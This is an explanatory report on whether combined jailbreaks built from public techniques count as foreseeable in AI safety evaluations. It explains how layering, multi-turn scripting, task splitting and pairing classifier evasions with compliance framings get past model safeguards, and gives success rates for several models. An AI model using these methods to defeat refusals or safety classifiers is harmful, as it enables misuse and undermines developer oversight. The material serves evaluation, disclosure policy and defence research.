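# Whether combinations of known jailbreak techniques count as foreseeable in safety evaluations

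## What a combined jailbreak is, and four meanings of "foreseeable"

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer many questions that their developers don't want them to answer. Developers therefore train the models to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network, and add other safeguards. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, meant to make a model produce output that these protections are designed to prevent.

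Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Security Leaderboard* that most jailbreaks combine several techniques, and many of these techniques are public. This raises a question for pre-release evaluation, the testing of a model and its protections before the public gets access. If a developer knew every technique in an attack, should it have expected the combination? The answer depends on how the techniques work together and on what "expected" means, which people who argue about jailbreaks seldom spell out.

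### The basic terms

A safeguard here means any measure against misuse. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines safeguards more narrowly, as technical interventions by developers. This report uses the wider sense because limiting access and monitoring accounts also stop attackers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic about one of its models, gives the usual reason for using several safeguards at once, which is that none is a perfect defence alone but together they make a model very hard to misuse. For that model, Anthropic lists safety training, access controls, offline monitoring and safety classifiers. A safety classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

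A technique is a reusable way of changing any request, such as framing it as role-play or writing it in a code. Researchers have catalogued techniques for years. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the attacks that need no inside access to a model into template completion, prompt rewriting and generation by another language model. A combined attack uses two or more techniques. Timm and colleagues, who work at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, call a technique a "primitive" and a combination a "composite". They call a composite a "variant" once every detail of its wording and format is filled in, which must happen before it can be sent to a model.

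A universal jailbreak is one attack pattern that works on most harmful requests in a domain, while a narrow jailbreak works only on particular requests or tasks. There is no agreed threshold for "universal". OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that succeeded on all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that succeeded on all ten with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, for a later model, required success on all five of its questions. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains. An attack that succeeded on eight questions out of ten would therefore be universal by their rule but at most a partial success by OpenAI's. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, uses "universal" in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*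 (2026) for added text that works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains.

Attack success rates can also be ambiguous. A rate of 60% might mean that an attack always works on six requests out of ten and never on the other four. It might also mean that the attack works on each request in 60% of attempts, in which case an attacker who can retry gets through within three attempts about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³, if the attempts are independent). Results can vary widely between attempts. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports a judge's scores from 0 to 1 for ten separate generations per prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five the scores ranged from the minimum to the maximum.

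Studies also differ in what they count as a success. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes getting past a refusal from getting a useful answer, and some studies measure only the first.

### Four ways of combining

Suppose a developer has decided that its model must never explain how to fold a paper boat, and the model refuses when asked directly. An attacker who wants the instructions can combine known techniques in roughly four ways.

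The most familiar way to combine techniques is to layer them in one prompt. The attacker might set the paper-boat question inside a story, add a false claim of authority and write the question itself in a code. Timm and colleagues divide the layers into a "core strategy" that carries the request, "augmentations" that support it, such as a persona or an appeal to authority, and "transformations" that change its form. Layers can also interfere with each other. They allowed only one transformation per attack, because a chain of them tends to make the prompt unreadable to the model.

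A combination can also be spread across a conversation. The attacker opens with something harmless, gets a partial answer and builds on it. If the later messages are fixed in advance, a tester can replay them. The six "follow-ups" in Timm and colleagues' collection are fixed in this way. An attacker who adapts to each reply is harder to plan for, because the full combination does not exist until the conversation is over.

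The attacker can also split the task into innocent-looking parts. One question is about making a crease sharp, another about why a flat sheet can hold an open shape, and a third about the geometry of hulls. The attacker then assembles the boat outside the model. @IT's *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (2026) reports a claim by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator that he gathered neutral-looking fragments from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and recombined them, alongside other techniques. The claim was unconfirmed when the article came out, and Anthropic had not yet commented on it in detail. Splitting is awkward for evaluators because no single reply has to contain anything forbidden, so a test that scores replies one by one would record a pass.

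Finally, the parts can target different safeguards. CNAS notes that since developers added classifiers, a harmful request has had to get past several machine learning systems instead of one. An attacker may therefore need both a disguise that gets the request past the classifier and a framing that gets the model to comply.

Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier misses 5% of paper-boat requests and the model answers 5% of those that reach it, so a plain request succeeds 0.25% of the time. A disguise that raises the classifier's miss rate to 80% raises the success rate only to 4% (0.8 × 0.05), and so does a framing that raises the model's compliance to 80%. Used together, the two techniques succeed 64% of the time, provided that neither spoils the other's effect. An evaluator who tested each technique alone and dropped the weak ones would miss this attack.

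Real attacks mix these four ways. A long conversation can contain layered prompts, and a single prompt can include a layer aimed only at the classifier.

### Why the parts might add up

The standard account of why jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which traced them to two weaknesses in safety training. The models attacked in that paper are long superseded, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* still refers to both weaknesses and to a large literature that has targeted them since.

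Wei and colleagues call one weakness "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these goals can conflict. An attacker can exploit this with a prompt that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing very unlikely text. One technique, prefix injection, tells the model to start its answer with a cheerful opening, so that a refusal would be an odd continuation. Another, refusal suppression, tells the model not to use the phrases that refusals normally contain.

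The other weakness is mismatched generalization. A model learns its general abilities from an enormous and varied body of text, and its safety behaviour from a much smaller one, so it can handle some kinds of input that safety training never covered. The paper's main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned the encoding in its general training and could follow instructions written in it, but had probably never been trained to refuse requests in that form.

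Techniques of different kinds plausibly add up because they work on different parts of a refusal. To refuse the paper-boat question, a model has to treat it as the forbidden kind of question, and its tendency to refuse then has to outweigh its tendency to comply. Encoding interferes with the first step and prefix injection with the second. Two techniques that exploit the same weakness may overlap more, and fixing that weakness may disable both. This is an interpretation of the theory, though, and Wei and colleagues did not set out to compare combinations of different kinds of technique with combinations of the same kind.

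The researchers compared combined jailbreaks with the individual techniques in them. Their main test used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's adversarial testing, and they labelled each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They did not grade the answers for quality or accuracy. The table gives the share of the 32 requests that got an on-topic answer. Where the researchers tested two versions of a technique, it gives both figures.

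| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Style injection (constraints on the style of the answer) | 22%, 34% | 25%, 9% |
| Request for website content | 38%, 50% | 0%, 0% |
| Combination 1: prefix injection, refusal suppression, Base64 | 56% | 66% |
| Combination 2: the same plus style injection | 69% | 84% |
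| Combination 3: the same plus website content and formatting constraints | 94% | 81% |

Each combination worked on more requests than any of its listed parts on both models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attacker could try the parts in turn. A fairer comparison is between the combination and all of its parts tried separately. On Claude, the three parts of Combination 1 worked on 0, 5 and 12 requests, so together they covered at most 17. The combination worked on 21, including at least four on which every part failed. The GPT-4 figures don't support the same conclusion. If the three techniques had succeeded independently of one another, trying each in turn would have worked on about 61% of the requests, slightly more than the combination's 56%.

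A smaller result in the same paper is perhaps the clearest example of techniques working better together than separately. When Wei and colleagues encoded only the request, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 9% of the requests. When they asked only for an encoded reply, the figure was 6%. When they did both, it was 34%. On Claude, the three figures were 0%, 3% and 38%, so a tester who tried each technique separately would have found almost nothing.

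Longer stacks were not always better. On Claude, the success rate fell from 84% with Combination 2 to 81% with Combination 3, a difference of one request that is probably noise. On a separate set of 317 requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks, Combination 3 reached 93% on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude, against 86% and 89% for Combination 2. All three combinations failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which apparently could not follow such complicated inputs. More recently, Timm and colleagues found that some of the techniques in their collection add almost nothing to an attack's success, or reduce it. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result is more troubling for evaluators, because a stack that fails when one model cannot follow it may work on a more capable successor.

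Mixing the two weaknesses may also protect an attack against targeted repairs. The most successful public jailbreak in the study, a role-play prompt called AIM, was also a combination, but it relied mainly on competing objectives. It succeeded on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play. Combinations that also used encoding worked on both models. Wei and colleagues concluded in their 2023 paper that combinations of simple attacks may be the hardest kind to defend against because there can be so many of them.

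### Four meanings of "foreseeable"

The warning clearly makes every later combination foreseeable in one sense of the word, but not in others. The rest of this discussion uses the four senses below, though none of the papers above divides the word this way.

An attack is *foreseeable as a class* if one could expect that some attack of its kind would work, without knowing which. Whether an attack meets this definition depends on how wide the class is. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. If the class is "jailbreaks", all of them are foreseeable, and the term doesn't distinguish one from another. The class "a public role-play framing plus a public encoding" is narrow enough to test.

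An attack is *foreseeable as an instance* if someone could have identified that particular combination before anyone used it. This standard is far more demanding. Timm and colleagues counted more than 100 million possible variants from 67 techniques, even after ruling out invalid combinations. A looser version requires identifying only the right combination of techniques, not the wording. Much disagreement about whether an attack was "new" may arise because some people have the stricter version in mind and others the looser one.

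An attack is *easy to find by search* if trying combinations more or less at random would turn it up with modest effort, so nobody needs to predict it. This depends on the model as much as on the attack. In Timm and colleagues' tests, 1,000 random variants included 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5. Ease of search also differs from what Anthropic calls discoverability, which is how easily an attacker can obtain a technique. A technique that is already public gets the top discoverability score even if no easy search would have found it.

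The *legal standard*, usually "reasonably foreseeable", concerns what a developer ought to have anticipated, and none of the technical senses settles it alone.

In the paper boat example, suppose a developer tests dozens of public techniques one at a time and none of them works. Two months after release, a stranger gets the folding instructions by combining a story framing, a false credential, an uncommon encoding and a scripted follow-up question. The attack was foreseeable as a class, since researchers had warned about such combinations for years, but not as an instance, because nobody could have picked those four parts, in that wording, out of 100 million candidates. How much effort it would have taken to find a working attack depends on what fraction of random combinations work on this model, which the developer never measured. If one in 200 works, a tester would need about 200 tries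 on average to find a working attack, though probably not the stranger's. If one in ten million works, the developer could have searched in good faith and found nothing. A court would still have to decide whether testing the techniques only one at a time was reasonable.

If the stranger had copied a well-known jailbreak word for word from a public forum, the attack would have been foreseeable as an instance, and the developer would have had little excuse for missing it. It would also have been the attack least likely to work because, as Timm and colleagues note, developers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. The researchers therefore took mechanisms from public sources and rebuilt most of the techniques in a new form before testing them.

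## How red teams record combined attacks

Suppose the developer in the paper-boat example learns of the stranger's attack and passes it to its red team, the people who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. The team has to log the attack, which combined a story framing, a false credential, an uncommon encoding and a scripted follow-up question. They could list it under any one of those techniques, under all four, or as a new kind of attack.

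The label a red team gives a combined attack can affect whether the system is evaluated again. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) recommends that organisations re-evaluate a system when new classes of attack appear. If the red team files the paper-boat attack under "role-play", it records no new class, so the recommendation does not call for another evaluation. The label may also affect later arguments about foreseeability, because an attack under a familiar heading looks more predictable than one with a heading of its own.

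### Several labels or one

MLCommons, an industry association that builds shared tests for AI systems, has a family of safety benchmarks called AILuminate. In version 0.5 of the AILuminate jailbreak benchmark, from October 2025, Goel and colleagues sort attacks on text models into three classes. Template-based attacks surround the request with ready-made text, such as a fictional scenario or a claim of special authorization. Encoding-based attacks change the form of the request, for instance with a cipher or a translation into a language that has little coverage in safety training. Optimization-based attacks search for the input most likely to produce a harmful answer.

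A combined attack can have several labels under this scheme, since attacks "may fall into multiple categories". The paper lists Don't Say No under both template-based and optimization-based attacks, and Disguise and Reconstruction under both encoding and optimization. Adding up the number of attacks in each class would count both of these twice.

Four months later, MLCommons adopted a stricter rule. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, presented version 0.7, which is a taxonomy and a testing method without results for individual models. They define its branches by mechanism, meaning the way a prompt manipulates the model, and ignore the kind of harm the attacker is after. There are four branches:

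- Perturbation changes the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning.
- Encoding Abuse hides the request in a code, in unusual characters or in a rigid format.
- Overt Carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules, or give it a persona that has none.
- Composition & Ordering relies on the arrangement of the prompt, for example harmless context before a harmful core, or fragments for the model to reassemble.

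The last branch covers a combined attack only if the arrangement of its parts is what gets it past the model's protections. A prompt that gives the model a persona and then asks an encoded question draws on Overt Carriers and Encoding Abuse, but the order of the two parts may not matter, in which case the prompt doesn't belong in the last branch.

Every prompt must go into exactly one "leaf", the most specific type in the tree. If a prompt uses several techniques, annotators choose the leaf that fits its dominant mechanism. Maple and colleagues write that prompts with no clearly dominant mechanism "are not modeled in the present formulation" and leave them to later versions. Their plans for future work include "emerging compound attacks".

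The rule makes sense for a benchmark because a prompt that belonged to several categories would inflate the coverage figures, and two annotators might label it differently. MLCommons adds in its summary of the work that evaluators find it hard to justify coverage claims to auditors and regulators when each organisation tests its own informal collection of attacks.

Maple and colleagues deliberately looked for prompts that combined several strategies when they gathered attacks for the taxonomy, so the collection probably includes combined attacks. But they kept revising the tree until every attack fitted one leaf. Each attack therefore has a single label, and nobody can use the labels to find out how common combined attacks are.

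The same problem affects the benchmark's first full results. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used the same taxonomy of four branches, eight categories and seventeen leaves to choose twelve known attacks. They applied the attacks to 264 harmful prompts and tested eight open-weight models. They excluded one attack from the analysis because their automated evaluator could not handle it. With the other eleven, 18.65% of responses broke the safety standard, compared with 11.08% without an attack. Role-play and template jailbreaks were among the most effective categories, along with attacks that put the request inside a structured format.

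Maple and colleagues keep the attacks themselves secret, partly so that developers can't train their models against them. That is reasonable, but it prevents readers from checking whether any successful role-play attack also contained an encoding. If one did, readers would attribute its success to role-play alone. A developer who studied the results would then work on role-play and might not address the encoding.

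Both versions also exclude attacks that take more than one message, so the scripted follow-up question would put the paper-boat attack outside the benchmark even if the other three parts were familiar. Some taxonomies do cover conversations. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes one that its creators refined through a red-teaming challenge and then used to label a set of multi-turn attacks in Italian. The taxonomy can also help defenders, since GPT-5 detected jailbreaks better when its instructions included it.

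### Labels for how the attacker made the prompt

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, organise attacks on a different principle. They ask whether an attack changes the forbidden question at all and, if so, how the attacker produces the changed version. This gives six categories for the 17 attacks they tested:

- Human-based attacks (three) are prompts that people had shared online.
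- Obfuscation-based attacks (four) disguise the question, for example by encoding or translating it.
- Heuristic-based attacks (three) use search algorithms to improve a prompt, usually starting from a jailbreak that a person wrote.
- Feedback-based attacks (four) revise the prompt in response to signals such as a score for the last attempt.
- Fine-tuning-based attacks (two) train a separate model to write jailbreaks.
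- Generation-parameter-based attacks (one) leave the question alone and change the settings with which the model produces its answer.

Several attacks appear both here and in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, often under headings that have little in common.

| Attack | Class in Goel and colleagues | Category in Chu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Template-based | Heuristic-based |
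| PAIR | Template-based | Feedback-based |
| GPTFuzz | Encoding-based | Heuristic-based |
| TAP | Encoding-based | Feedback-based |
| DrAttack | Optimization-based | Obfuscation-based |

These are all published, named methods, so the two schemes disagree even before anyone combines them. One scheme groups PAIR and TAP together, while the other separates them. The fact that an attack belongs to a known category is therefore weak evidence that a developer should have expected it, at least until someone specifies which list of categories they mean and what it sorts by.

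### The same attack in three records

One of the 17 attacks in *JailbreakRadar* is called "Combination". It comes from Wei and colleagues' 2023 study, and *JailbreakRadar* describes it as Base64 encoding with prefix injection and style injection. The table shows where it would go in each scheme. The last entry is *JailbreakRadar*'s own classification, and the other two come from applying the published rules.

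| Scheme | Entry for the attack |
|---|---|
| AILuminate, version 0.5 | Two labels: encoding-based for Base64, template-based for the two injections |
| AILuminate, version 0.7 | One leaf, probably under Encoding Abuse |
| *JailbreakRadar* | One entry, "Combination", under obfuscation-based |

The middle entry is the least certain. Maple and colleagues list Base64 among encoding and formatting tricks, and the same list includes steering a model with prefixes and suffixes, which may cover prefix injection. Encoding Abuse therefore looks like the right branch, but it is harder to say that Base64 dominates the attack. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Base64 was the strongest of the three parts on Claude v1.3, but the better version of style injection matched it on GPT-4. If annotators judged dominance by effect, they could need to label the same prompt differently for each model.

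The version 0.7 rules avoid this by classifying each prompt solely on what an annotator can observe in its text, so different annotators should reach the same label. But the label doesn't show which part of the attack worked. Finding that out requires testing the parts separately.

Even the entry with its own name may be incomplete. Wei and colleagues included refusal suppression in every combination that used style injection, but the description in *JailbreakRadar* doesn't mention it. A tester who rebuilt the attack from that description alone might build a weaker version and overestimate the model's safety.

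Still, a separate entry makes it possible to compare a combination with one of its parts, which a log with only the heading "obfuscation" does not. Chu and colleagues put 160 forbidden questions to nine models, all now old. On average, Base64 alone succeeded on 16% of the questions and the combination on 28%. The combination did better on seven of the models, including GPT-4, where it succeeded on 74% of the questions against 49% for Base64. It did slightly worse on Vicuna and Llama 2, two of the weaker models. On Llama 3 it succeeded on 15%, well below the 39% that the researchers got by simply asking.

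### What earns a new entry

Version 0.7 has a procedure for attacks that don't fit the existing definitions. Maple and colleagues first try to sharpen those definitions. If that fails, they state what is new about the attack, propose a branch for it and search for other attacks that use the same trick. They then reclassify the whole collection with the new branch, and keep the branch only if it explains something the old tree didn't. Their example is a prompt that exploits the limit on how much text a model can read at once.

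A combination of known techniques would probably fail this test, because each part already has a leaf. It could pass if the parts together manipulated the model in a way that none did separately, but annotators would have to show that other attacks worked the same way. Attacks that become famous, for instance through press coverage or rapid uptake among practitioners, can enter the collection by a faster route, but each must still go into a single leaf.

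This is the closest any of these schemes comes to defining a new attack, but it defines only a new mechanism. None of them has a rule for when a combination of known techniques counts as new.

Some other well-known lists are even less useful for recording combined attacks. According to Maple and colleagues, some organisations classify attacks by their potential harm, including the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks. On such a list, the paper-boat attack would have the same label as a plain role-play prompt that produced the same instructions. The taxonomy from HackAPrompt, a prompt-hacking competition, has a class for "compound instruction" attacks, but these aren't necessarily combined attacks, because a prompt can contain several instructions and use only one technique.

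Promptfoo, a company that makes a testing tool for AI applications, gives combinations their own entries in its public vulnerability database. One entry describes a framework that automatically chains simple changes to a prompt. It lists six models on which researchers had evaluated the framework, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. Another entry, *Agentic Red-Teaming Uncovers Novel Jailbreaks*, describes a language model that selects and combines human-written principles, such as rephrasing a request or adding context.

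Each entry covers a way of generating combinations, so a single entry can stand for thousands of attacks. Both also use the word "novel" for jailbreaks made from familiar parts. The individual prompts may well be new even though the method that produced them is in a public database. The attacks are therefore foreseeable as a class, though perhaps not individually, and red teams can't record both facts in a log that only allows "known" or "novel".

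### Combining techniques as a test setting

Promptfoo users can also generate combined attacks by turning on a setting described in *Composite Jailbreaks Strategy*. The tool applies several methods to a harmful request and checks whether any of the resulting prompts gets through. It divides these methods into ten "techniques", which frame the request to encourage an answer, and eight "evasions", which disguise it from filters. When the two are combined, the technique targets the model and the evasion targets a classifier.

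By default, the tool pairs each selected technique with every evasion, so selecting all ten techniques and all eight evasions would give 80 pairs. The tester can also choose whether to disguise the request before framing it or to disguise the whole framed prompt. Trying both orders doubles the number to 160 for each harmful request, which is small for an automated test. Another mode applies everything on the list in one chain. Promptfoo claims that combinations are often more effective than single techniques, and gives plausible reasons but no figures.

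This setting is good evidence that people who test AI systems expect some combinations to work. A public tool combines techniques by default once the tester turns the strategy on, so a developer who had tested them only one at a time could hardly argue that nobody thinks of combining them.

The setting is much weaker evidence about any particular attack. The tool can only combine the techniques on its list, which doesn't include a scripted follow-up question. Its default mode produces pairs, so a tester would have to force in an extra technique to combine three. The setting also doesn't show how often combinations succeed against a well-protected model. A company might offer it because customers ask for it, or because it is easy to build once the single techniques are in place. Anyone using the tool as evidence against a developer would also need to know that the relevant techniques were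 on the list before the model's release.

### Novelty and duplicates in bug bounties

Outsiders report many jailbreaks, some of them through bug bounties, in which a company pays people who find flaws in its products. A software company usually pays the first person to report a flaw and rejects later reports as duplicates. This works well when two reports concern the same faulty code, but it is less clear how to treat two jailbreaks that share three techniques out of four.

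OpenAI avoided the problem in its GPT-5 bounty by offering to pay for success on its test questions, regardless of how the attack was built. A combination of known techniques could win as easily as an original attack. Only the first team to succeed could win the smaller of the two prizes, which also settled how to handle duplicates for that prize.

A programme may apply further criteria to submissions, but outsiders can't check whether it does. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that both grade submissions against rubrics that participants can't see. Their main complaint is that one developer might treat a flaw as critical while another considers it minor. The hidden rubrics also make it unclear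 how the programmes treat combinations. If a programme rejects an attack made of public techniques, the researcher can't tell whether the reviewers considered it a duplicate, too narrow or not harmful enough.

Participants must also sign non-disclosure agreements. Those in Anthropic's programme may not reveal any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these terms make it unclear whether a researcher may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

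This affects what each developer could have foreseen. A particular combination may be known only to one company and one researcher. If it later works on a competitor's model, the first company could have foreseen that specific combination, but the competitor could have foreseen only the class it belongs to. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged for members to share information of this kind. How much they share is not public, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish it.

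Outside these bounties, there are few places to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The main exception is Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, which it set up after the US government suspended access to the model. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit without signing an agreement. Submitters can also tell other developers about the same jailbreak, and can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

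Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some developers may prefer not to receive reports, citing legal scholars' warning that a record of a model's risks could later "help plaintiffs establish negligence". This is a guess about motives, and they concede that overworked safety teams could also explain the silence. Still, developers have an incentive not to log combined attacks, because a log is evidence that they knew about the danger. An empty log is therefore poor evidence that an attack was unforeseeable.

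Google gives a different reason for keeping jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme: fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. If such defences work well, a developer could use one report to block many related combined attacks, and it would be reasonable to expect the developer to do so. Otherwise, each report helps the developer block little more than the attack it describes.

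Some secrecy is reasonable, since a criminal could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want developers to publish their grading rubrics and accept reports all year round. Both have a stake in the matter, as Barton-Cooper has submitted jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release.

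For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and pay rewards. They model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would also publish figures on how often jailbreaks occur, which would require a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same jailbreak. The proposal doesn't include one. If a second stranger got the paper-boat instructions with the same story, credential and follow-up question but a different encoding, the clearinghouse would have to decide whether that was a new jailbreak or a duplicate.

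## The view that combinations of public techniques are foreseeable by default

One view is that any combination of public techniques counts as an expected attack unless there is a special reason to treat it as new. On this view, the developer should have expected both strangers' attacks because both consist of known techniques, so it doesn't matter whether the second is a duplicate. Nor can a developer who never tested combinations excuse itself by saying that nobody had used this one before.

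FAR.AI comes closest to defending this view, although its researchers present it as a claim about minimum security. They also have the most direct evidence for it, from a study that tested 1,500 combinations on each of several leading models.

### Public parts, little skill and existing defences

Timm and colleagues took most of their jailbreak techniques from published papers, code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers, all of which a developer's own red team can read. According to FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes with a Google search.

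Combining the techniques doesn't seem to take much expertise either. Gleave discussed the study in a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, and said that many of the most effective techniques aren't technical and are more like talking a gullible person into something. He said almost none of them work alone, but they work when stacked.

Showing that a developer could have foreseen the attacks doesn't show that it could have stopped them, but FAR.AI argues that other companies already do. Timm and colleagues list defences that developers have described publicly and use in released products, such as input and output filters and monitors that read a model's reasoning before the user sees an answer. Anthropic introduced classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI followed with layered defences in ChatGPT Agent two months later.

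If all three claims hold, an evaluation that leaves out combinations looks incomplete. Timm and colleagues recommend that evaluations cover combined attacks as well as individual jailbreak prompts, and that developers turn each jailbreak their red teams find into a reusable template for later tests.

Like Promptfoo, Artificial Analysis routinely tests known techniques. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December 2026 that includes a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

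### How FAR.AI built its test

The AI Security Leaderboard, which FAR.AI launched on 29 July 2026, compares SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues attacked each model with requests about chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

They wrote 72 requests for each domain, 360 in all. Half were technical questions whose content was dangerous in itself, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half were less technical but openly stated a harmful purpose.

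The attacks came from the collection of 67 techniques: 23 core strategies, 21 augmentations, 17 transformations and 6 follow-ups. The researchers drew two sets of combinations from it:

- For the random set, software assembled 1,000 attacks. It spread them evenly across the core strategies and chose everything else by chance, subject to a few rules that excluded invalid combinations.
- For the expert-guided set, one experienced red-teamer specified 500 attacks by hand. This person also had to spread them evenly across the core strategies, but could choose which personas, encodings and follow-ups to add.

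Running 1,500 attacks on 360 requests for every model would have been too expensive, so the researchers screened the attacks in stages. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new requests. Finally, it had to meet the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak across all 72 requests in the domain.

Three automated graders checked whether the model had really complied, whether the response addressed the request, and whether it contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist written for that request. A response counted as a success only if all three graders agreed. On 600 human-labeled responses, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so the published counts are more likely too low than too high.

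The graders didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so the study measures how often the safeguards failed but not how much the answers would have helped an attacker.

### What the search found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
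| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

About one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 was for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these attacks were easy to find by search.

Ordinary safety testing would have missed the difference between the models. When Timm and colleagues asked the 360 questions without any jailbreak, ten times each, Claude Fable 5 answered none, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. Maple and colleagues warn more generally that two systems can score similarly on plain requests but differ a lot in how easily an attacker can get past their safeguards.

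FAR.AI's cost figures for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are averages, calculated by dividing what it spent by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply that the whole random search cost roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, not counting the work of building the toolkit. These totals are arguably more important than the averages, because they are about what each developer would have had to spend to discover the problem, which is a trivial amount for a company that trains frontier models.

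The $14,200 figure comes from a different calculation, which gives a lower bound, at 95% confidence, on what an attacker would have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists. It also gives estimates for the two weaker models. The calculation assumes an attacker who tries each combination on a few requests, tests the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first reliable jailbreak. Excluding biology, where no universal jailbreak turned up, this attacker would spend between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. The gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models is then between 70 and 140-fold, so FAR.AI's headline claim of a hundredfold gap still holds in this fairer comparison. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap is at least 24-fold.

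The launch post also gives an average of $24 for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5. The corresponding estimate for the modelled attacker is $206. An attacker who needs one reliable jailbreak has to pay to confirm its reliability, and gains little from finding many near-copies of it. Both figures apply only if the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

The biology results are perhaps the best evidence of an omission. None of the four models had a universal jailbreak in that domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's system blocked at least 97% of plain requests about biology before the model produced any text, but no more than 3% of those in any other domain. Grok 4.5's system blocked over 80% of the biology requests and almost none about explosives or cyberattacks. Both developers evidently had working filters but applied them unevenly.

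Gleave gave Cognitive Revolution a more charitable explanation. Companies started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take about a year to refine. Dangerous questions are also easier to identify in biology than in chemical weapons. International conventions already list the chemical agents, and the sensitive part is manufacturing, which overlaps heavily with ordinary industry.

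The biology result may also look better than it is, because the graders missed a third of the real biology jailbreaks in the validation sample. If they missed successes at that rate for every attack, one that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only about 67% and fall short of the threshold. The errors can't be that uniform, because ten expert-guided attacks passed the biology threshold on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the evidence for "no universal jailbreaks" is weaker in biology than in cyber, where the graders missed only 11%.

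The paper-boat developer's excuse depends on which of these models its own model resembled. A search costing a few thousand dollars would have turned up dozens of working attacks on a model like Grok 4.5, but none on one like Claude Fable 5. In the second case, a developer who had run the search could fairly say that it had looked. The argument therefore supports a duty to test combinations, but doesn't show that a developer is at fault whenever a combination gets through.

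### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

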